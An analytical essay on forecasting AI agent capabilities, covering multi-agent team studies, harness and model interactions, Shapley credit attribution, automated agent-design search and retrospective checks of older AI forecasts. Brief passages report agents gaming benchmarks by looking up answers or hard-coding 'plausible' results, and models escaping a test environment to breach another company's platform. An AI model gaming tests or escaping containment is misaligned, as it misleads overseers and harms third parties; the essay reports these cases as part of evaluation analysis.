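All arrangements had the same instructions and tools. Kim and colleagues also say they matched the computing budgets, but their other figures don't fit that. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three centralised agents could take 3 steps each in up to 5 rounds, for a total of 45. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns and hybrid teams 44.3. The reported successes per 1,000 tokens imply that hybrid teams used almost five times as many tokens as single agents.

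| Task | Single agent | Best team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 35% |

Across all six benchmarks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, and decentralised teams, the best type of team on average, succeeded 47.7% of the time. So the average effect of using a team was close to zero, although teams scored 28 points higher than single agents on one task and 40 points lower on another.

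A possible reason, judging from the logs, is that some tasks divide more naturally than others. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. A centralised team gave each of these jobs to a different agent, though only the crafting needed one. Financial questions are easier to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. Kim and colleagues also say that teams spread a fixed budget too thinly, but that explanation is weaker if the teams had more turns.

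The choice of model for each role mattered too. On web research, centralised teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored 2 to 5 points higher than teams that used the same two models with the roles swapped. This held for models from all three companies tested. The differences are small, but a configuration that lists only "two models, centralised" doesn't specify which model has which role, and that may affect the score.

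### A rule for when teams help

Kim and colleagues' main conclusion is that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Their regression measures this with an interaction between the single-agent score and the number of agents. Its p-value, the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were none, is 0.004 in the basic analysis. It rises to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, when the analysis accounts for similarity between results on the same benchmark. The paper describes the rule as robust because the single-agent score by itself, a different term, stays below the cut-off in this analysis. That term shows only that tasks easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams.

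The software and command-line benchmarks provide better evidence. The rule matched 15 of 16 cases there, but each score rests on just 20 tasks. Teams will look useful if the single agent scores low by chance and harmful if it scores high by chance, so the rule would match some cases even if it were false. Luck is unlikely to explain the largest gains. GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the software tasks alone and 25% to 35% in teams.

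The study by Kim and colleagues is less successful at predicting scores. Its 20-parameter formula explains 37% of the variation among configurations held out from the fitting, while a version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. The full formula includes five measures of coordination, such as how many messages agents send, but each measure has a single value per arrangement. With only five arrangements, the regression can hardly separate the measures' effects.

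The formula does better at choosing an arrangement. It picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a model that used only general ability. But these configurations came from the same benchmarks as those used to fit the formula. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on web research, the formula predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three, with a score of 56%. The hybrids scored 39%, 44% and 40%, and another arrangement beat them every time, scoring 48% to 50%.

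None of these experiments used as many as a thousand agents. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine and found that the best number depended on the model and how the agents were arranged. Their formula for the number of turns, fitted to teams of one to four, would give about 400,000 turns for a thousand agents, but extrapolating that far makes little sense. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that token use per agent is lowest with about eight agents on its software-building tasks, but a larger team could still do better work while using more tokens per agent.

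### Changing the harness and the model together

The ideal experiment would try every model with every harness on every task. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, came closer than most, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. (They use "harness" for the system that runs the tests.)

Kapoor and colleagues used 12 model versions, counting different reasoning settings separately. With 12 usable pairs of harness and benchmark, they had up to 144 configurations, though they skipped some expensive ones. A full grid of 12 model versions, nine harnesses and nine benchmarks would have 972. Many of those would make little sense, such as a code-repair harness for airline customer service, so it would be a mistake here to assume that the parts can be combined freely. Still, the team could compare two harnesses on only three of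 the nine benchmarks.

The tests were run in a standardised way, and the cost of each run was recorded. Specialised harnesses beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing research papers and 11 of 12 on repairing software. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. More reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, so it doesn't always bring the steady gains that Astra made from medium to maximum effort in the standard harness.

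The most important interaction between model and harness was in web browsing, where Claude models did better with BrowserUse and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. A developer who chose a harness by testing one company's models would have picked the worse one for the other's. Kapoor and colleagues also report a ninefold cost difference between SeeAct with GPT-5 and BrowserUse with Claude Sonnet 4, though accuracy differed by only two points. But both the model and the harness differ in that comparison, so it can't show how much of the extra cost came from the harness.

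Harnesses sometimes score differently for reasons unrelated to the quality of their design. One harness for the airline test contained examples from the test. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they excluded the results. In three other benchmarks, about 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Fixing these obstacles could raise scores without improving the harness's design.

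The leaderboard's main results describe the combinations it tested and don't predict the missing ones. Predicting them would be risky, as the reversal in web browsing shows. Averaging each harness over all models, and each model over all harnesses, would hide that reversal.

### Dividing the credit

An agent's score can also be split among its parts. The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, does this by imagining that a developer upgrades the parts one at a time, in every possible order. The value of a part is the average change in the score when the developer upgrades it:

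$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of $n$ parts, $S$ is the set already upgraded, and $v(S)$ is the score with those upgrades.

Astra's results give a small example of two upgrades, from no reasoning to maximum effort and from the standard harness to the adapter. The score was 35.2 with neither upgrade, 62.7 with maximum effort alone, 96.7 with the adapter alone, and 98.6 with both.

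| Order | Gain from effort | Gain from the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Effort first | 62.7 − 35.2 = 27.5 | 98.6 − 62.7 = 35.9 |
| Adapter first | 98.6 − 96.7 = 1.9 | 96.7 − 35.2 = 61.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 14.7 | 48.7 |

The two values add up to the total gain of 63.4 points, which is the method's main attraction. But effort didn't add 14.7 points in either order. Someone who already has the adapter and pays for maximum effort should expect to gain about 2 points. The values would be the same if effort added 14.7 points with both harnesses, so they can't show whether two upgrades interact.

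Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, used Shapley values in a benchmark called CapaBench. They divided an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, all run by default on a small model, Llama 3 8B. They then switched every combination of modules to a stronger model, keeping the rest of the agent the same, which gave 2⁴ = 16 configurations. Nine test models shared one baseline, so each task had 9 × 15 + 1 = 136 configurations.

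The action module had the highest value in mathematics and theorem proving, while reasoning mattered most for operating a computer. Reflection usually added little. The modules also interacted strongly. On algebra problems, the all-Llama agent scored 21.6%. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet only for planning lowered the score to 18.4%, though the paper calls this an improvement. Using Claude for both planning and action raised the score to 63.2%, and using it for reasoning as well raised it to 78.0%.

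Yang and colleagues then tested whether the values could identify good new combinations by building agents from high-value modules, which could come from different models. Choosing among ten models for each of four modules gives 10,000 possible agents, of which only 136 were measured.

| Task | Best single model | Mix chosen by Shapley values | Sum of the values plus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 37.5% | 43.3% | 62.6% |
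| Route planning | 71.9% | 74.4% | 78.9% |
| Ticket ordering | 62.9% | 67.2% | 95.8% |
| Mathematics | 86.6% | 83.8% | 96.1% |
| Theorem proving | 85.3% | 86.8% | 86.6% |

The last column, which is not from the paper, adds the highest published value for each module to Llama's score. This assumes that Yang and colleagues chose the modules this way. On the two remaining tasks, the mix scored the same as Claude alone.

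The mixes beat the best single model on four of seven tasks, so the values are a useful guide to what to try next. But they predict the score poorly. Their sum is almost 29 points too high for ticket ordering. It is accurate for theorem proving, where three of the four highest-value modules are Claude's and the experiment had already tested them together. In mathematics, the four highest values belong to four different models, and the mix did worse than Qwen 2.5 alone.

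The overestimates arise partly because the experiment never tested strong modules from different companies together, and partly because choosing the highest of nine noisy values tends to select values that are high by chance. The values also depend on the default model. When Yang and colleagues replaced Llama with GPT-3.5 Turbo on a robot task, 92% of the pairwise rankings of reasoning modules stayed the same, but only 58% of those for reflection modules did, close to the 50% expected by chance.

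The number of test runs needed to compute Shapley values also grows quickly as parts are added. An agent with 20 replaceable parts has over a million configurations, and each may need hundreds of runs. *SkillShapley* (2026), which divides credit among the steps of an agent's written instructions, notes that most methods of estimating Shapley values were built for settings where testing a combination takes relatively few resources.

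The more basic problem for a capability forecast is that a Shapley value averages a module's effect over every order in which the modules could be upgraded. With four modules, half the weight comes from cases where the module is upgraded either first or last. The capability ceiling depends only on the best complete agent, so how much a module helps an agent made mostly of weak parts may be irrelevant.

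### Letting a program search for designs

CapaBench cannot find an agent with a fifth module because its list has only four. Researchers have therefore written programs that search for new designs. Some of these programs still work from a list. According to *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), AgentSquare and Archon recombine modules, much as Zwicky combined the parts of telescopes. Other programs write the agent's code, so nobody has to list the options in advance.

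*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) introduced an early method of this kind, Meta Agent Search. A language model, the "meta agent", receives an archive of earlier designs and their scores. It describes a new design, writes the code, and twice reviews its own work to check that the idea is new. The program tests the agent on validation tasks. If the code fails, the meta agent can revise it up to five times. The program then adds the new agent and its score to the archive and repeats the cycle.

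The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) goes further by letting coding agents rewrite their own code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the newer system tests each change instead. It selects agents from an archive, has them write modified versions of themselves, tests the new versions, and adds some of them to the archive for later selection.

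A program that keeps an archive of earlier designs can return to one that scored poorly and add the missing part, so it can find combinations that help even when no single change does. In the algebra example, a program that kept only improvements would have rejected Claude's planning module because it lowered the score by 3.2 points, and might then have missed the combination of planning and action.

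Later systems allow more of the process to change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how promising whole family lines of agents are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses fixed rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and that this has produced gains in several domains.

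Gains from a search are easy to overstate because the top score is partly luck, as in the earlier example of 40 noisy scores. A search also builds on the winner, so its next attempts may refine a design that was never better than the others. Testing the final agent on new tasks would reveal an overstated gain, as long as the developer doesn't repeatedly use those tasks to choose between designs.

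A search can also find ways to score well without doing the work. On Kapoor and colleagues' benchmarks, some agents found the answers online, and others wrote "plausible" results into their code to pass the tests. A program that selects agents only by score would count these tricks as improvements, along with the airline harness that contained test examples. Someone has to read the winning agents' logs, or at least have another program check them for suspicious behaviour.

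Extra computation can also be mistaken for better design. If a new agent calls the model ten times and the old one calls it once, the comparison should include a version of the old agent that also gets ten attempts. Searching for a better design also costs money, which matters for deployment. A search that costs $5,000 and finds a design that saves 10 cents per task pays for itself after 50,000 tasks.

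### What a search adds to a hand-made list

Suppose the best configuration on a forecaster's list scores 60% on new tasks, and a search finds an agent that scores 70% on them under the same budget. If the difference is too large to be luck, the forecaster's ceiling was at least 10 points too low. The forecaster should then check whether the list covers the new agent. The agent may combine familiar options in a way the forecaster hadn't tested, in which case the list doesn't need a new component. Or it may include something the list doesn't cover, such as a tool the agent builds halfway through a task. In that case, the forecaster should add a component for whether an agent can change its own tools.

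We learn much less from a failed search. Even 1,000 tested agents are a tiny sample of the programs that a language model could write, and the meta agent is probably biased towards designs like those in its training data. The researchers also fix parts of the system themselves. Meta Agent Search supplies basic functions for calling models and using tools, because starting from nothing would be inefficient. If the underlying model and the time limit are fixed too, the search can't show what would be possible with a different model or a longer run. A list made by hand may include options that no search was allowed to try.

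Forecasters can therefore use each method to check the other. They could start the search from several very different configurations on the list, then add to the list any new kinds of component the search finds.

### Whether the next model still benefits

A harness may work well only with the model it was tested with. The two settings that OpenAI recommends helped both Sol and Astra, which suggests that keeping earlier reasoning is useful across at least two generations of its models. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. This suggests that large gains are possible for another company's model too, although clearing every level doesn't guarantee a score of 100%, because the score also depends on the number of actions.

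The evidence on teams is less consistent. The three newer models that Kim and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, had the same general ability score. On web research, the best team did 7% better than a single agent with GPT-5.2, but 39% and 41% better with the two Gemini models. Independent agents did 22% worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 and 6% to 11% better with the Gemini models. All three models were new when the researchers tested them, but are now well behind Astra.

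To check whether an improved harness still helps, a forecaster needs four scores, one for each pairing of the old and new models with the plain and improved harnesses. Suppose the improved harness raised the old model's score from 40% to 55%, and the new model scores 70% with the plain harness. Adding the same 15 points would predict 85% for the new model with the improved harness. If the new model already does what that harness was designed to do, the actual score might be 71%, or even 68% if the extra instructions interfere. The ceiling would be 71% in the first case and 70% in the second, where the plain harness does better, so the forecaster should keep the plain harness on the list.

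## Earlier lists of possible designs compared with what was built

Old forecasts can show whether people are able to list the right designs in advance. Four documents written between 2019 and 2023 describe future AI systems in enough detail to compare with what developers had built by 2026. Only one used morphological analysis, so the others need some reinterpretation before anyone can score them.

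### Many services or a single agent

In 2019 many writers on advanced AI pictured a single rational agent with its own goals, which would improve itself until it surpassed humans. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued for a different model, "comprehensive AI services". In this model, many systems would each perform tasks for people, and one of the services would be developing new services. Agents could exist, but only as one kind of product, and progress wouldn't depend on them.

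The two pictures differ in several components at once. This table separates them and adds a rough summary of what is common in 2026.

| Component | Single agent | Services | Common in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | one general mind | many components, each focused on a task | a few general models that do many tasks |
| Goals | lasting goals of its own | bounded tasks | mostly tasks that people set |
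| Learning | the agent learns as it acts | development is separate from use | training first, then use with little further learning |
| Improvement | the agent rewrites itself | many systems contribute to research | AI tools help human researchers |

Drexler was largely right about goals, learning and improvement, but less accurate about the trained model. He argued that the best way to build broad capabilities was to combine well-focused ones. Developers instead trained very general models and used instructions and harnesses to get focused behaviour from them, so copies of one model can translate a contract, write code and check each other's work. Drexler partly anticipated this when he pointed out that a translation system could know a great deal about the world and still only translate.

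With two options for each of the four components, there are 16 possible combinations, and the debate was mostly about two of them. Developers built a third, which takes its general model from one of those two and most of its remaining components from the other.

In his more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler claims that events have moved in the direction he anticipated. He writes that systems with several components have become dominant, that coordinating them has become central, and that "agentic" workflows are organised around doing tasks rather than pursuing independent goals. He expects the same structure to work for far more capable AI. Competing models would propose plans, people would choose among them with AI advice, specialised systems would carry out bounded tasks, and others would check the results.

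This is a fair description of many workflows, but the spread of multi-component systems is weak evidence for Drexler's side of the argument. A general model with a browser and a file of notes has several components, and so would a long-running agent that pursued its own goals. Better evidence would show whether systems stay within their tasks. The OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and breached another company's platform were taking a test, which is a tightly bounded task. The breach suggests that giving a system a bounded task is not enough to keep its behaviour within bounds, though it doesn't prove that the models had lasting goals. Drexler had written in 2019 that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed further study.

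It is also hard to say what would have proved Drexler wrong. He writes in one chapter that the services model is both a description and a recommendation. He could therefore count services as confirming the description and free-running agents as developers ignoring his advice. The recent essay says it analyses options and doesn't make predictions. Events are a fair test of his account of how AI development works, but not of his account of how it should work, and someone other than him should judge the result.

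### When parts move into the model

Scoring gets harder because the boundary between a model and the system around it moves. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines a "compound" system as one with at least one AI model and other components that process data in ways the model did not learn in training. People once debated whether GPT-4 was one model or a system of eight. Under this definition, the answer depends on whether OpenAI trained the eight "experts" together with the part that chooses between them. Two people who disagree only about how that part was trained could therefore disagree about whether GPT-4 supports Drexler.

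*System-to-model innovation* is the paper's term for when developers take something that worked as an addition to a model and build it into the model's design or training. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. Its successor AlphaGo Zero combined the two in a single network, learned without human games, and beat AlphaGo 100 to 0. AlphaGo Zero still used a separate search procedure to look ahead, so only part of the system was built into the model.

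Step-by-step reasoning followed a similar path in language models:

1. Users found that a model did better on hard questions if the prompt told it to reason step by step. This is *chain-of-thought prompting*. The model stayed the same, and the extra instruction was part of the harness.
2. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model, o1, that reasons this way by default. Users no longer needed the instruction.
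3. The length of the reasoning became something to adjust. OpenAI reported that o1's performance rose as it spent more time thinking, and DeepSeek and Alibaba soon announced reasoning models of their own.

A list from 2022 might include a component called "prompt" with two options, "plain" and "step by step". In 2022, a model given a plain prompt usually answered straight away. o1 reasons at length when given a plain prompt, so the same entry now refers to a different kind of system. The list might also have no component for how long the model thinks, which has become important since 2022.

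A forecaster can make a list last longer by naming components for what they do. The question "Does the system reason before it answers, and for how long?" still made sense after o1, but "Which prompt does it use?" did not. Recording where each component is, such as in the prompt or in the trained model, is also useful because anyone can change a prompt, but retraining requires access to the model and enough chips.

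The move also gave developers a new choice about where to spend money. Schiestle and Imbrie quote an example from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, in which raising the cost of a query from 1 cent to 15 cents improves performance as much as raising the cost of training from $1 billion to $10 billion. At an extra 14 cents a query, longer thinking is the cheaper option for the first 64 billion queries or so. (The true number would be higher if the larger model also cost more to run.)

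Schiestle and Imbrie chose their examples to show that this kind of innovation occurs, so the examples aren't evidence of how often it does. One example is OneGen, a model that both finds relevant documents and writes the answer. Schiestle and Imbrie say there is no evidence yet of widespread adoption. Parts may also move out of the model. Drexler expects developers to move knowledge from the model's parameters into separate stores that people can update. Forecasters therefore can't assume that everything now in the harness will end up inside the model.

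### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (TAI). She started with the computation that training would need using 2020 methods, then allowed for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that this approach treats computation as the key bottleneck.

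Nobody knew how much computation the training would need, so Cotra used biology as a guide. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, count six frameworks. Three assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a human brain, and differ in whether it learns from short, medium or long tasks. Cotra gave these three most of the weight. The others are based on the size of the human genome, the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, and the computation all animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution.

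For the three neural-network versions, the calculation is roughly

$$T = F \times H \times D.$$

Here $T$ is the total training computation. $F$ is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much information as a person takes in during a second. $H$ is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds the model has to work before it gets useful feedback. $D$ is the number of examples it needs, which grows with its number of parameters. Depending on the assumed horizon, the median for $T$ ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, a ten-million-fold difference.

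This is a narrow list of designs. It covers one broad kind of system with different sizes and amounts of training, and has no separate components for tools, harnesses or teams. The formula includes computation at run time, as $F$, but uses it to set the size of the model and therefore how much computation training requires. It has no option for letting a finished model think longer about hard questions than easy ones.

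Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), thinks most of its structure has held up and attributes the late date mainly to one number, the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra's report and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, but they projected that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. Their figures implied that effective computation for training would grow 3.6-fold a year, while later data from Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

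Cotra took her estimate mainly from a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 68% a year. She then lowered it, because researchers can optimise directly for a simple benchmark but not for transformative AI. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment explains about a third of the error. The rest comes from using an image benchmark as a guide to progress in general AI. (Experiments on training algorithms suggest that part of the 200% is really a result of larger budgets, so the split between hardware and algorithms is less clean than these figures imply.)

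The forecast accounted for all new designs with that one percentage. Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's model, openly states its version of the assumption, which is that developers will reach AGI by improving and scaling up current approaches, without discovering a new paradigm. Using a percentage means that the forecaster doesn't have to name the inventions, but also that nobody checks which ones it is supposed to cover.

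Reasoning models are a good test of this. Alexander accepts that they produced a visible jump around 2024 in the length of tasks AI could do, and that Cotra wasn't measuring this parameter. He thinks the effect is too small to matter in a calculation that spans twelve orders of magnitude. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the effect explains a huge amount of the recent speed-up. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, compared with about a hundredfold increase between earlier generations, and concludes that much of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. A commenter answers that long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far the approach can go.

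These positions are closer than they sound, because an omission can matter little when predicting a distant date but a lot when estimating how capable next year's best systems could be. Suppose reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in training computation, as an estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues suggests. At 10.7-fold growth a year, omitting it shifts a predicted date by about one year. That is hardly noticeable in a forecast of the 2050s, but it is half the period covered by a 2023 forecast of the best systems of 2025.

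The forum reply also objects to the evolution framework, in which more than 90% of the computation happens in nematode worms. Alexander had argued in his review that the highest and lowest frameworks cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the answer. The reply argues that anyone who gets a result like the one about worms should still distrust the process that produced it. Alexander seems to be right about the arithmetic, but averaging over the designs on a list doesn't protect against a design that isn't on it.

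It may be unfair to call the forecast wrong, because its date is still decades away and critics are comparing it with current expectations, which could also be mistaken. The growth rates are fairer to criticize because researchers have since measured them. When Cotra circulated the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux", and she wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other component.

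### A story about language models

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" on LessWrong. He described a single future, year by year, and tried to make it as realistic as he could.

His story describes the system around the model in unusual detail. Companies first turn large models trained on text and images into chatbots. Programmers then build systems he called "bureaucracies", in which many calls to a model feed into one another. In the story's 2025, researchers build a pretrained model into a larger system and use reinforcement learning to train the whole system to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. In 2026 the same methods produce AI assistants that do useful work.

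Kokotajlo's general recipe, a pretrained language model with surrounding software and further training by reinforcement learning, is close to what developers use in 2026, and closer than the recipes in the other three documents. The details are less accurate. Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy at the level of strong human players in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, and it used a separate planning program to steer a language model. Kokotajlo also expected the largest models to stop growing around 2024, but Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 25 times as much training computation as GPT-4.

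A single story is easy to check, but readers learn little from it about other possible designs. Kokotajlo didn't claim that other designs were impossible, so it would be unfair to count each one he left out as an error. People still read this story, rather than others that forecasters wrote in 2021, largely because its predictions turned out well. If a hundred people had each written a detailed story, one story would probably have looked impressive by now, even if none of the writers had special insight.

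### The UK scenarios two and a half years later

The UK scenarios of 2023 came from workshops that reduced 32 combinations to five. They run to 2030, so nobody can yet say which was closest. But GO-Science also described the technology of the time and listed open questions about it, and some of these can be checked against its 2026 update.

The 2023 document discusses "wrappers" such as Auto-GPT, which let a language model break a goal into smaller tasks and use online tools. It notes that users found Auto-GPT often got stuck in a loop of questions and answers, and that agents could complete only fairly basic tasks on their own. It lists memory, planning and self-correction as the likely obstacles, and raises the question of whether truly autonomous agents would be available by 2030.

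By 2026, GO-Science described systems already operating "with high autonomy". It cited METR's finding that the length of software task a leading model could complete about half the time rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. It added that this holds for one kind of task, at partial reliability. Models had also learned to reason before acting, and the 2023 document had left open which approach to this would work. The experts had noticed the right parts of the system but seem to have allowed for much slower progress.

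The axes used to build the scenarios left out most of this detail. The low end of the 2023 capability axis, where AI only responds to requests, was out of date by 2026, although the scenarios were set in 2030. In the 2026 set, even the lowest capability score describes AI that writes nearly all code and beats experts at software engineering and cybersecurity. "Open Frontier" scores 1 for capability and the scenario it replaced scored 3, yet the new one probably describes more capable systems. Anyone who compares only the scores will conclude that GO-Science became more pessimistic about AI.

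The axis for access set big technology companies at one end and open models at the other, but features of both ends are now present together. A few companies dominate the frontier, and GO-Science expects that to continue. Meanwhile, China has become the leader in openly available models, and many abilities just behind the frontier are becoming cheap and common. A single axis can't represent this combination, but two could, with one for who leads and one for how far behind the open models are.

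In its own comparison of the two sets, GO-Science says the access score for its slow-progress scenario rose from 1 to 2, but the score listed in the scenario is 3. GO-Science also merged two of the old scenarios into one, so changes in the merged scenario's scores reflect editing as well as events.

The comparison is a fair test of whether the experts noticed the important features of AI systems, but not of the scenarios themselves, which were never meant as predictions. GO-Science prepared them quickly for a summit in November 2023, gave them no probabilities, and said that the real future would probably contain elements of all five, a description that almost any outcome would fit.

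### What developers release and what they keep quiet

These comparisons depend on knowing what developers have built. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in 2026, draws on public information and correspondence with developers to document 30 leading agents. It covers chat products that can use tools, web-browsing agents, and agents that automate business workflows. Most run on a handful of model families, mainly GPT, Claude and Gemini. That fits the pattern of a few general models filling many roles, which is the clearest departure from the specialised components Drexler had in mind.

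The index also found that most developers share little information about safety, evaluations and effects on society. Forecasters can therefore learn more from the public record about what a product is for than about how well it works or what its limits are. Companies also use systems internally before selling them, and some systems are never sold. A design from an old list that seems never to have been built may be in use inside a company that hasn't mentioned it.

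Because the record has gaps, it is easier to confirm that a listed design exists than to show that it doesn't. One working example proves that a design is possible, but a design that nobody has announced may be impossible, secret, unprofitable or untried.

### How much four cases can show

Omissions look more obvious in hindsight. In 2020, a forecaster could have listed a hundred components that seemed as important as thinking time, most of which would have made no difference, so leaving it out seems strange only after o1. Hindsight also makes successes hard to judge. Drexler's report has dozens of chapters, so a reader who knows what happened can find passages that look prophetic and others that look foolish.

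Four cases are also very few. Suppose a strict judge decided that all four documents had missed an important component. If only half of all such documents did so, four chosen at random would still all do so one time in sixteen. These four also weren't chosen at random. They are well known, in English, and written by people who moved in overlapping circles, so errors in one could easily recur in another. For example, the LessWrong reply notes that Kokotajlo has praised Cotra's model.

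A better test would start with a random sample of old forecasts, including forgotten ones. One group of people would turn each forecast into a list of components and options, using only its text. A different group would list the configurations that developers had built by a fixed date, without seeing the forecasts. The groups would compare their lists only after finishing both. The comparison should also include a simple baseline forecast, such as "the same kinds of system as today, but larger", because a list of designs is useful only if it does better than the baseline.
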